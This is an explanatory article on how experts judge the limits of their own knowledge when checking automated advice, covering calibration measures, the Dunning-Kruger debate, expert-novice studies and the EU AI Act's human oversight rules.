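# Experts' awareness of their own knowledge gaps and their review of automated advice

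## What experts are asked to do when they check automated advice

In expert review of automated advice, a person who knows the field checks a computer system's output before anyone acts on it. Radiologists do this with software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. Physicians do it with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which answer questions in ordinary prose. A reviewer can catch a mistake because she knows better than the system, or because she notices that she doesn't know and goes to find out. Psychologists have studied this kind of noticing since at least the 1970s, mostly by giving people questions and asking how sure they are of their answers, with no machine involved.

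### One wrong sentence

Suppose a general practitioner sees a 67-year-old woman who takes a low weekly dose of methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis and now has a bladder infection. The physician describes the case to a language model and asks what to prescribe. Most of the answer is sound, including the suggestion to check the patient's kidney function. But it also recommends the antibiotic trimethoprim and says the methotrexate dose is too low to be a problem. This is wrong, because both drugs interfere with the body's use of folate, and together they can dangerously suppress blood cell production even when the methotrexate dose is low.

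The physician's next step depends on what she knows and how aware she is of the gaps in her knowledge. If she knows the interaction well, she sees that the sentence contradicts what she knows and picks another antibiotic. If she doesn't know whether the two drugs interact and is aware of that, she has a recognised gap, and she takes a minute to check a drug reference.

Or she may have come to believe, years ago, that the interaction matters only at the high doses oncologists use. The model's sentence matches that belief, so she would easily accept it. She would accept it almost as easily if she had never heard of the interaction and assumed she knew both drugs well. In both cases she has an unrecognised gap, which is something a person does not know, or has wrong, without being aware of it.

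Only a gap that a physician doesn't recognise leaves her with no reason to check. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard framework for self-assessment, proposed by Nelson and Narens in 1990, that distinguishes monitoring from control. Monitoring is judging the state of one's own knowledge, which a physician might do by seeing whether the relevant facts come to mind or by recalling similar patients. Control is acting on that judgement by treating the patient on what she knows, looking something up, or referring the patient to a specialist. She therefore looks something up only after judging that she is unsure, and she doesn't make that judgement when she doesn't recognise the gap.

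Nobody can inspect their own knowledge directly. Fraundorf and colleagues explain that people instead infer how well they know something from indirect signs, such as how much information comes to mind, whether or not that information is right. In their simplest example, a student has learned a wrong rule for factoring quadratic equations. She gets the answer wrong, then checks it with the same rule and finds no error. Similarly, the physician's mistaken belief about methotrexate would have led her to the same error unaided, and she also uses that belief to judge the model's sentence.

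A prescriber who doesn't doubt automated advice may still have outside reasons to check it. A pharmacist may call her, or her clinic may require a database search for every new prescription to a patient on methotrexate. These safeguards work because they don't depend on her doubting the advice.

Metaknowledge is knowing what one knows and what one does not know. It can be good in general and poor in particular. For example, a physician may be right that her pharmacology is solid but wrong to think she knows about a particular pair of drugs. The particular kind seems to matter more for someone reviewing an answer line by line. Eva and Regehr, whose work Fraundorf and colleagues discuss, similarly argue that physicians rarely need to grade their overall ability and much more often need to spot the specific case on which they should slow down. Fraundorf and colleagues, however, think that both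 kinds are probably valuable and that nobody has yet compared them properly.

### Who counts as an expert

A person can formally qualify as an expert through a licence, years in practice or a test score, and these criteria select different people. The physician in the example meets the first two but might do badly on a short test about methotrexate.

A credential shows what someone could do when they earned it. Fraundorf and colleagues warn that physicians may underestimate how much they have forgotten since training, so without outside feedback they can still overestimate their knowledge years later. A credential also covers more than the work its holder does. An orthopaedist who treats only adult hips and knees still holds a qualification that covers shoulders and children. Years of practice measure exposure, not correct knowledge, and the difference matters most where people don't learn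 of their mistakes.

A test score comes closest to what a reviewer needs, but it covers only the topics on the test. Also, if researchers select experts for their high scores on the same questions used to examine their self-knowledge, the experts will have made few mistakes on those questions, leaving few chances to see whether they notice their mistakes.

An expert, in the broad sense, is a person with training, credentials or tested knowledge in a field, and a finding about "experts" means little unless the reader knows which of these the researchers used. The choice also matters in practice, because institutions usually appoint reviewers by credentials and experience, but a reviewer needs to know about the specific point a sentence makes to notice that it is wrong.

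### Advice, and the ways to misuse it

Automated advice is a score, classification, answer or draft that a computer system gives to a person who decides what to do with it. Such advice differs from an ordinary measurement. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) contrasts a laboratory analyser, which supplies data for the clinician to interpret, with a diagnostic system, which supplies an interpretation.

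How hard advice is to check depends heavily on its form. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at the spot. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis that a language model offers in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. He calls this a hypothesis, since no trial in his review tested it. If it holds, the physician with the wrong belief about methotrexate would check the advice using the same knowledge she would have used to prescribe, so her wrong belief would affect the check too.

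A reviewer can err by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance), as the physician would if she dismissed the suggestion to check kidney function. An institution that worries only about over-reliance can push its staff into under-reliance. Sánchez notes that a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who overrides a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information.

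Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation. It is one possible cause of over-reliance on a particular piece of advice, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. The physician could over-rely on the model without showing automation bias. She might read every line of its answer slowly, compare each one with what she knows, and still accept the trimethoprim. Sánchez defines automation bias as accepting recommendations while disregarding contradictory information, and the physician had no such information on the point that mattered.

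### Why institutions count on expert review, and what the law expects

Expert review is appealing partly because people hope that experts and automated systems will make different kinds of mistakes. An expert can also consider information the system never received, such as something a patient said in passing. Responsibility is also clearer, because a hospital can name the licensed clinician who made a decision, whereas blame for a system's output is spread across the people who built, bought and used it.

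Legislators have relied on the same idea. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 sets out what that means. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which follows the consolidated law as of 27 July 2026, lists what providers must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

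- understand the system's capacities and limitations properly, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act itself calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

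Every item on the list concerns the machine or the overseer's attitude to it, and none mentions the limits of the overseer's knowledge of the subject. The Act comes closest in its rules for deployers (the hospitals, employers and public bodies that use a system). They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The rule does not require these experts to be able to tell where their competence stops.

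One safeguard in Article 14 would work without reviewers having to doubt themselves. When a remote biometric system, such as one that recognises faces at a distance, identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the double check is considered disproportionate under the law. A second reviewer can compensate for the first reviewer's unrecognised gaps to the extent that her own gaps are different. For example, two physicians who had learned the same wrong rule about combining methotrexate with trimethoprim would both approve the prescription.

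These requirements are not yet binding. The Act's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI inside regulated products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own safety legislation. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, but it softened a neighbouring duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure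 that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

Most medical devices that contain AI fall under the 2028 date, according to Sánchez, but this is not settled. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would keep these devices within the Act but exempt them from its high-risk requirements. The Commission could still add specific rules later. The physician's language model may fall outside the high-risk category if it is a general chatbot not marketed for medical use.

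It is also unclear how a regulator would establish that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 paper, treats defining when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised her own automation bias as an open problem, and expects testing to be complex too. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the Act puts the burden of awareness on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Sánchez points out that a reviewer can satisfy a demand for a "human in the loop" by countersigning a recommendation she has not examined.

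### Two claims that need separate evidence

People who worry about expert review often fail to separate two claims. The first is that experts misjudge the gaps in their knowledge and are sure of things they have wrong. The second is that this misjudgement causes them to miss errors in automated advice. Researchers have tested the first claim far more directly, because testing it requires only experts, questions with known answers and a record of how sure the experts were.

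Reviewers can let an error through even when they know the relevant facts or recognise that they don't. A physician who knows that trimethoprim and methotrexate should not be taken together can still miss a sentence recommending both because it is the fortieth she has read that afternoon. She may also notice it but doubt what she knows because the advice is worded confidently. Fraundorf and colleagues report that people sometimes fail to seek help even when their confidence is low, perhaps because asking takes time and can be embarrassing in front of colleagues.

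Existing work on overconfidence does not settle the matter either. Fraundorf and colleagues cite a review that links physicians' overconfidence to errors in their own diagnoses, but reviewing somebody else's answer is a different task. Researchers who have studied physicians working with language models have often not established what caused their results. In one trial, access to a model did not measurably improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The investigators proposed several explanations, including poor prompting and the dismissal of correct suggestions, but, as Sánchez points out, they measured none of them.

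The two explanations for a missed error also call for different remedies. More time and a warning about automation bias might well help a physician who skims, but they would do little for the one with the false belief, because she would compare the sentence with that belief again. She needs an outside check, such as routinely consulting the drug reference.

To support the causal claim, researchers would have to record what each reviewer believes about a point, and how sure they are, before showing them any advice, then plant an error on that point and see who catches it. Even a strong association would leave doubt, because the questions that produce confident mistakes may also be those where a wrong answer looks most plausible. A better test would change the reviewers' awareness. Researchers could tell a random half of them which topics they had got wrong, without giving the right answers,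 and check whether that half then caught more of the planted errors.

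## How awareness of knowledge gaps is measured

Researchers mostly measure how well people recognise their own knowledge gaps in one of four ways. Some ask people to rate their confidence in each answer in a quiz. Others ask for a range that should contain a number the person doesn't know. A third method is to show people a list of terms, some of them invented, and ask which ones they know. The fourth is to ask people to rate their own knowledge or guess their score. A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

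### A quiz with a confidence rating for each answer

The participant answers questions with known answers and states, for each, the probability that she is right. *'Trust Me, I'm an Expert'* (Dinerstein, 2024) reproduces a true-or-false item used in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024). The participant must judge whether a statistical test result of p = 0.03 means that the null hypothesis (the assumption that there is no effect) has a 3% chance of being true. It does not, though this is a common misreading. A psychologist who answers "true" with 95% confidence has a gap she does not recognise, whereas one who answers "true" with 50% confidence is also wrong but knows she is guessing.

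When a question has two options, the confidence scale usually runs from 50% to 100%, because anyone who thought their answer was less than 50% likely to be right would have picked the other one. Measuring overconfidence requires a numerical scale. Fraundorf and colleagues point out that many medical assessments use phrases such as "somewhat confident", and nobody can say how often a somewhat confident physician should be right. Such phrases can still show whether physicians are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

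Overconfidence is the simplest measure:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers right

A negative result means underconfidence. Because the result is an average, opposite errors can cancel out. Someone who is 20 points too confident on half the questions and 20 points underconfident on the other half scores zero.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, looks at each answer separately. Let f be the stated confidence, as a number from 0 to 1, and let d be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then:

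Brier score = average of (f − d)²

Lower is better. A right answer at 95% confidence adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the total before averaging, and a wrong answer at the same confidence adds 0.95², or 0.9025. (Some authors, including Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, add up the squared error over every answer option, which doubles the figures for two-option questions.)

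A poor Brier score can come from knowing little or from judging one's knowledge badly. Allan Murphy's split, published in 1973, helps to tell these apart. It groups the answers by confidence level. Let p be the overall share right, p_k the share right at confidence level f_k, and w_k the fraction of all answers given at that level. Then:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

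uncertainty = p(1 − p)

calibration error = sum over levels of w_k(f_k − p_k)²

resolution = sum over levels of w_k(p_k − p)²

Calibration error is zero when the answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Resolution is high when the share right differs a lot from one confidence level to another, so that her confidence sorts her answers. It ignores direction, however. Someone who was right less often the surer she felt would also get a positive resolution. Separation, from J. Frank Yates's work, does register direction:

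separation = average confidence when right − average confidence when wrong

### An expert and a non-expert answer 100 questions

Suppose an expert and a non-expert each answer the same 100 two-option questions, and each uses only two levels of confidence. The numbers are invented.

| | Expert | Non-expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-confidence answers | 72 at 95%: 64 right, 8 wrong | 52 at 90%: 36 right, 16 wrong |
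| Lower-confidence answers | 28 at 70%: 16 right, 12 wrong | 48 at 60%: 24 right, 24 wrong |
| Share right | 80% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 88% | 75.6% |
| Overconfidence | 8 points | 15.6 points |
| Brier score | 0.147 | 0.258 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.240 |
| Calibration error | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| Resolution | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| Average confidence when right | 90% | 78% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 80% | 72% |
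| Separation | 10 points | 6 points |

The expert's average confidence is (72 × 95 + 28 × 70) / 100, or 88%, which is 8 points above her accuracy of 80%. Her Brier score is (64 × 0.05² + 8 × 0.95² + 16 × 0.30² + 12 × 0.70²) / 100, or 0.147. Her eight wrong answers at 95% confidence account for almost half of that. The same calculations for the non-expert give a gap of 15.6 points and a Brier score of 0.258.

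The expert does better than the non-expert on every overall measure, but she is more confident when she is wrong. Her average confidence in her 20 wrong answers is (8 × 95 + 12 × 70) / 20, or 80%, compared with 72% for the non-expert's 40 wrong answers. Separation doesn't show this because her confidence in her right answers exceeds the non-expert's by even more.

Her overconfidence is also lower in good part because she makes few mistakes. Overconfidence equals the share of answers that are wrong times the confidence when wrong, minus the share that are right times the doubt when right, where doubt is 100% minus confidence. For the expert, that is 0.20 × 80 − 0.80 × 10, or 8 points. If she had got 40 questions wrong, with the same confidence when right and when wrong, her overconfidence would be 0.40 × 80 − 0.60 × 10, or 26 points, above the non-expert's 15.6.

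The Brier score has a similar problem. Merkle and Hartman treat uncertainty as a property of the forecasting environment, which makes sense when everyone forecasts the same events. In a quiz, the event is that the person's own answer is right, so uncertainty depends on how much she knows. Uncertainty accounts for 0.080 of the 0.111 difference between the two Brier scores here, so reporting only those scores would mostly show that experts know more.

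To see how useful the ratings would be in practice, suppose each person looks up only her lower-confidence answers. The expert rechecks 28 answers and catches 12 of her 20 errors, while the non-expert rechecks 48 and catches 24 of her 40. Both catch 60% of their errors, but the expert needs far fewer look-ups. She is left with eight errors and the non-expert with 16, so the expert is clearly the better choice on the final count. But she holds all eight wrong answers at 95% confidence, so her own doubts would not lead her to recheck them.

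Some researchers directly observe whether people choose to answer a question or decline it. Fraundorf and colleagues describe a procedure by Koriat and Goldsmith in which people could decline to answer general knowledge questions and lost money only for wrong answers. The researchers then made them answer every question. People were wrong far more often on the questions they had declined than on those they had chosen to answer, so they had recognised many of their gaps. The wrong answers they had chosen to give despite the penalty show the gaps they had not recognised.

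The estimates require many questions. Merkle and Hartman warn that Murphy's split gives biased values in limited samples and often requires researchers to round the ratings into groups first. When a group contains only a few answers, chance alone makes its proportion of correct answers differ from the overall average, and that difference is counted as resolution.

A quiz also changes the awareness it measures, at least a little. Suppose a physician has never heard that trimethoprim and methotrexate interact. If a researcher asks her whether they do, she can infer from the question that there is something to know, and she may well answer with 50% confidence. She would then be counted as aware of a gap that she would have overlooked at work. A quiz is better at detecting the unawareness of a physician who wrongly believes the interaction matters only at high doses, since she has an answer ready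 and no reason to doubt it.

### Ranges for unknown numbers

For quantities, researchers often ask participants for a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value, with a 5% chance that the value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. The hit rate is the share of ranges that contain the true value, and it should be about 90% for someone who is well calibrated. In *Overconfidence*, a set of teaching notes, Collins reports that when people give such a range for the length of the Nile, it typically contains the right answer only about half the time. He calls this overprecision, to distinguish it from overestimating one's own performance and from ranking oneself too high among other people.

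The width of a range also indicates how much a person thinks they know. A physician who expects an infection to clear up in two to eight weeks is admitting that she doesn't know precisely. If she says four to five weeks and it takes nine, she had a gap she didn't recognise. Fraundorf and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave wider ranges when they were less sure. People therefore seem to have some sense of what they don't know, but their hit rates are poor because they don't widen their ranges enough.

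The hit rate on its own is easy to game because it doesn't depend on how wide the ranges are. Someone could give nine extremely wide ranges and one extremely narrow one and score the ideal 90%. The hit rate is also imprecise when the quiz is short. On ten questions, a perfectly calibrated person would get seven or fewer hits about 7% of the time. And the method works only for numbers, so it could test what a reviewer believes about a safe dose but not whether she knows that two drugs interact.

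### Terms that don't exist

An overclaiming test detects when people claim to know things that don't exist. Participants rate how familiar they are with a long list of names, events and terms, some of which are made up. A physical science list might include the invented term "cholarine" alongside real terms such as "hydroponics". Delroy Paulhus and a colleague designed the technique in 1990, according to Paulhus Lab's *Overclaiming*. *The Over-Claiming Technique* evaluates a version in which 20% of the items are made up.

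Claiming to know a real item is a hit, and claiming to know an invented one is a false alarm. The scoring comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell a signal from noise from how readily she reports a signal:

hit rate (H) = real items claimed ÷ all real items

false-alarm rate (F) = invented items claimed ÷ all invented items

accuracy (d′) = z(H) − z(F)

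bias (c) = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A person with higher accuracy is better at telling real items from invented ones. A negative c means she readily claims to know items, and a positive c means she is cautious about doing so.

Imagine a list of 80 real and 20 invented terms. An expert claims 72 of the real terms and five of the invented ones, so her hit rate is 90% and her false-alarm rate 25%. A non-expert claims 40 and two, for rates of 50% and 10%. The expert's accuracy is 1.28 + 0.67, or about 1.96, and the non-expert's is 1.28. Yet the expert has claimed more terms that don't exist, and the bias measure shows why: hers is −0.30 and the non-expert's is 0.64. A researcher who reported only accuracy would find that expertise helps, and one who reported only false alarms would find the opposite.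 (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning propose that real expertise reduces overclaiming, according to OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of the journal that published their paper.)

People might claim to know invented terms simply to look good. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, the bias measure correlated with other measures of self-enhancement and was unrelated to cognitive ability. It remained valid when the researchers warned participants that some items were fake. Accuracy is more like a knowledge test score. *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique* (Paulhus and Harms, 2004) found that it was strongly associated with scores on two standard IQ tests.

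The method is useful because a claim to know an invented term can't be true, but it doesn't check claims about real terms. The physician with the wrong belief about methotrexate would truthfully say that she is very familiar with it and with trimethoprim, and both answers would count as hits. So overclaiming tests mainly detect a readiness to feel or claim familiarity. That readiness might matter if a language model cited a drug trial that never took place, but it would matter less if the model described a real drug wrongly.

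### Overall self-ratings

The simplest method is to ask participants for a single number: how many questions they think they got right, where they think they rank among others, or how expert they feel (self-perceived expertise). Fraundorf and colleagues cite reviews in which physicians' self-assessments predicted their objective performance only weakly to moderately, although the studies reviewed did not always distinguish calibration from resolution.

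A person's overall rating of their own knowledge doesn't show whether they know where their gaps are. A physician might estimate that she'll answer 85% of pharmacology questions correctly, and score exactly 85%, without knowing which 15% she got wrong. An overall rating can also differ from the person's confidence in individual answers. Merkle's *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* discusses a study by Gigerenzer and colleagues in which people guessed their total number of right answers fairly accurately, even though their confidence in each answer was too high.

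Asking people to rank themselves adds a difficulty, because their answer also depends on what they believe about everyone else. Collins explains a model by Moore and Healy in which people have imperfect information about how they did and even less about how others did. After an easy test, a student who feels she got 90% might cautiously estimate 80%, because the usual mark is 70% and she may have missed a trick question. She also raises her estimate for the other students above 70%, but by less than she raised her own. If she did get 90%, she has underestimated her score but ranked herself above the others. Hard tests produce the reverse, with students overestimating their scores and ranking themselves below the others. A researcher who used "overconfidence" for both measures would reach opposite conclusions about the same student.

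### Why hard questions make people look overconfident

People tend to be more overconfident on hard sets of questions than on easy ones, and they are often underconfident on very easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported this hard-easy effect in 1977, with overconfidence changing to underconfidence at about 75% right on two-option questions. The effect complicates comparisons between experts and non-experts, because a given quiz is easier for experts. In the example above, the expert got 80% right and the non-expert 60%, so the hard-easy effect alone could make the non-expert more overconfident, which is the direction of the difference in the table.

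Much of the hard-easy effect, in which people seem overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, comes from how overconfidence is calculated. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, imagine four measurements in which people's confidence and their true rate of correct answers are both 75%, so they are not overconfident. By chance, they score 80% on two measurements and 70% on the other two. Subtracting each score from 75% makes them look underconfident by 5 points on the first two and overconfident by 5 points on the others, so chance alone produces a hard-easy effect. The limits of the scale also contribute, because someone who gets everything right can't be overconfident, and someone who gets half right on a scale that starts at 50% can't be underconfident.

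Merkle makes the same point more generally. Across a series of tests,

covariance of share right and overconfidence = covariance of share right and confidence − variance of share right

and the hard-easy effect appears whenever this is negative. That is guaranteed if scores vary more from test to test than average confidence does. Using a model of how people report confidence, he shows that they will in almost any realistic experiment. Even a perfect judge, whose every rating equals her true chance of being right, shows the effect, and so does a bored student who enters ratings at random. Merkle concludes that finding the effect tells researchers nothing about how good a judge is.

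Measured overconfidence also depends on how the questions are chosen. People often answer by a rule of thumb, for instance that the more familiar of two countries has the larger population. Such rules usually work, but quiz writers like surprising facts, where they fail. Juslin and colleagues reviewed 95 sets of results from questions that researchers had selected and 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% in both. People got 64% of the selected questions and 72% of the random ones right, so overconfidence was 9 points on the selected questions and 1 point on the random ones. Difficulty explains only part of this difference. Among hard sets with the same share of correct answers (65%), overconfidence was still 10 points for selected questions and 5 for random ones.

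In data from their own laboratory, correcting for the ends of the scale and for the arithmetical dependence reduced the slope of the hard-easy effect from −0.63 to −0.20, which was no longer clearly different from zero. The review does not rule out a different result for experts, because it covered only questions on which participants had no extensive professional experience.

Researchers who compare experts with non-experts have to adjust for question difficulty, which can change the result. Dinerstein reports that the experts' better calibration in Han and Dunning's data disappeared after this adjustment. Giving experts harder questions can also mislead, because the easiest way to find questions that experts get wrong is to look for ones with a wrong answer that seems right. Similarly, if researchers plant only convincing errors in a system's advice, reviewers will probably seem more overconfident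 than they would with the system's typical mistakes.

### The dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning published four studies in which people took tests of intellectual or social reasoning and estimated how well they had done. Kruger and Dunning sorted participants into quarters by score and plotted each quarter's average result next to its average self-estimate. The bottom quarter overestimated itself by far the most, a pattern that became known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. They proposed that the skills poor performers lack are the same ones they would need to notice their mistakes.

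Critics accept the pattern but dispute the explanation. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, compare it to height and weight. The shortest 25 people in a group of 100 will not all be among the 25 lightest, so on average they will rank higher for weight than for height. This is regression to the mean, which occurs between any two imperfectly related measures and needs no explanation specific to short people. The usual plot increases the effect because it uses the same test score both to sort people into quarters and to judge their self-estimates.

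A pattern very much like the published plots can arise even when low scorers have no special lack of insight. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, self-estimates have the same average and spread, and the two correlate at 0.3. The bottom quarter will average about 41 and estimate about 54, which is 13 points too high. The top quarter will average about 79 and estimate about 66, which is 13 points too low. If general overconfidence then adds 10 points to every estimate, the bottom quarter overestimates by 23 points and the top quarter underestimates by only 3.

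If everyone instead rated themselves 10 points too low, the pattern would reverse, and the best performers would appear to misjudge themselves the most. Katherine Burson and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2006 when they made quiz questions hard by requiring very precise answers. People generally rated themselves pessimistically, and the worst performers estimated themselves fairly accurately while the best badly underestimated themselves. This result is hard to explain with the dual-burden account.

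Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, replied that the critics had overlooked studies designed to avoid these problems. Feld and colleagues grouped economics students by their grades in earlier courses instead of by the exam score used to measure their overestimation, and the pattern became smaller but remained. It also remained when researchers corrected for unreliable tests. In two studies with more than 3,500 participants each, Jansen and colleagues found that self-estimates best fit a model in which poor performers were worse at judging whether their answers were right. Dunning also cites evidence that doesn't depend on plotting self-estimates against scores. Of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 failed, and only three of those knew it before they watched a video of themselves. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the students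 who passed thought they had failed.

McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, answered that removing measurement error doesn't remove regression, since height and weight would still be imperfectly related even if one measured both exactly. They accept that a model with a difference in insight fit Jansen and colleagues' data slightly better than one without. But when Jansen and colleagues plotted their data by quarters, the two models' predictions were indistinguishable. A 2023 paper, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*, favours fitting a curve to all the participants instead of averaging quarters, and reports that the one existing study with percentile self-ratings largely failed to support the hypothesis when analysed this way. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with David Dunning of Dunning-Kruger Fame* (2024), Dunning objects that critics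 concentrate on the first two studies of the 1999 paper and ignore 25 years of later research.

The critics seem to be right that the plot isn't good evidence that poor performers lack insight, since it would look much the same if they didn't. Poor performers may still be worse at spotting their own errors, and McIntosh's own experiments suggest that they sometimes are. He and his colleagues had people point at dots flashed on a touchscreen and rate their success after every attempt. Less accurate people had poorer resolution, meaning they were worse at telling which attempts had succeeded. The researchers then gave them bigger dots, and gave accurate people smaller ones, until everyone hit about half. After that, the less accurate people overestimated themselves no more than the others did, but their resolution was still poorer. The researchers could detect this remaining difference only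 because people had rated each attempt.

McIntosh and Della Sala agree with Dunning that using a wrong rule in the belief that it is right can cause real overconfidence. Dunning describes a study in which people worked out what £100 would become after 20 years at 5% compound interest. The answer is £265, but some people believe that money grows in a straight line and answer £200, and they are quite confident because they are applying a rule. People with no rule in mind are more aware that they don't know. The physician who wrongly thinks methotrexate interacts with trimethoprim only at high doses is in the same position, and she could hold that belief even if she scored in the top quarter of any pharmacology test.

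## Experts and non-experts compared

People who know more about a subject are not always better at telling where their knowledge stops. On the same questions, experts get more right than non-experts, and their confidence exceeds their accuracy by less. But they are at least as confident in their wrong answers as non-experts are in theirs. Experts are somewhat better at recognising invented terms, but when they give a range for an unknown number, it misses the true value about as often as a non-expert's range does. Experts do better on some of these measures because they know more answers, so those results are not evidence that they judge the limits of their knowledge better.

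### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Han and Dunning compared experts with non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. According to Dinerstein, they chose the experts by title or degree and recruited the non-experts online. Everyone answered questions in the field and rated their confidence in each answer. One climate question was whether the average air temperature had risen by about 3.1 °C in the past 100 years. The actual rise is less than half of that. In an investment question, a woman buys $1,000 of stock on margin, using $500 of her own money and borrowing the other $500 from a broker. The stock loses half its value and she sells it. She is left with nothing, because the remaining $500 repays the loan, but someone who assumes that she loses only half of her own money will answer $250.

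The experts were less overconfident than the non-experts overall, and more confident in their right answers. But they were also at least as confident as the non-experts in their wrong answers, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as poorly, a measure called resolution. Han and Dunning conclude that expertise "conceals awareness of what one does not know". Dinerstein adds that the results were much the same when the researchers defined experts by years of experience instead.

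The experts' lower overall overconfidence is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded the research, says in its summary that the experts' advantage could come from getting more answers right, as in the earlier worked example.

The experts' greater confidence in their right answers is also hard to interpret, because non-experts get many answers right by luck. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two people each answer 100 two-option questions and both know exactly which of their answers are guesses. When each knows the answer, she is always right and is 90% confident. When she guesses, she is 50% confident.

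| | Expert | Non-expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers known | 80 | 20 |
| Answers guessed | 20 (10 right) | 80 (40 right) |
| Share right | 90% | 60% |
| Average confidence when right | 86% | 63% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 50% | 50% |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Highest possible resolution | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The expert and the non-expert are equally aware of the gaps in their knowledge, although the expert's average confidence in her correct answers is 22 points higher. The non-expert's correct answers include 40 lucky guesses, which lower her average.

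The example also shows why equal resolution is ambiguous. Resolution can't exceed p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers, so someone who gets nearly everything right can't score high. Both people here have a resolution of 0.04, which is 44% of the maximum for the expert but only 17% for the non-expert. Han and Dunning's experts may therefore have separated their right answers from their wrong ones better than their raw resolution suggests. That resolution was still low, so their confidence was a poor guide to which answers they should have rechecked.

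Confidence in wrong answers is more informative because lucky guesses don't affect it. Unlike real experts, both people in the table would be only 50% confident whenever they were wrong. But experts and non-experts get different questions wrong, which complicates the comparison. For example, if 20 of 100 questions are misleading, an expert and a non-expert might both get all 20 wrong with 80% confidence. The expert knows the other 80 answers, while the non-expert guesses them and gets 40 wrong at 50% confidence. The expert's average confidence when wrong is then 80%, and the non-expert's is (20 × 80 + 40 × 50) / 60, or 60%. The expert looks much less aware of her errors, although the two were equally sure on every question they both got wrong. Comparing only experts and non-experts who missed the same question would avoid this problem.

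Expertise may make an expert surer of her mistakes, or it may only remove the mistakes she would have doubted. Either way, she feels no need to check most of her remaining errors, so the difference may not matter to an institution choosing a reviewer.

The effect of question difficulty is less settled. Dinerstein reports that when Han and Dunning adjusted for it, experts lost their advantage in calibration and showed "greater overconfidence than citizens". He doesn't say whether this happened in all three fields, and the paper's abstract mentions only that experts were less overconfident in general. If the reversal holds up, the unadjusted result describes how overconfident experts are on a given set of questions, many of which are easy for them, while the adjusted result describes how overconfident they would be on questions as hard for them as the originals were for non-experts. The adjusted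 result is closer to the situation of a reviewer whose automated system makes mistakes mainly on difficult points, but the adjustment may partly measure how misleading the hard questions are.

*STL* (2023) offers a little evidence from a task more like review. It tested people on formal specifications, which are mathematical statements of how a system should behave, and recorded their confidence in their judgements. Participants overall were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be of little practical use. The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The test could have missed a moderate difference in a group that small, so the result is compatible with Han and Dunning's but adds little to it.

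### Claims to know invented terms

Experts are better than non-experts at recognising that they have never heard of something. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found that the more people knew about a topic, the less likely they were to claim knowledge of invented terms in it. They found this in a meta-analysis of 17 of their own studies, in comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and in an experiment in which they manipulated expertise.

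The experiment matters because the other studies can't rule out that people who learn a lot about a topic were already more careful about their claims. Pooling 17 studies gives a more precise estimate than any one of them could, but it isn't independent replication, because the same team ran them all and any flaw in its usual method could recur. The team describes the protection as modest.

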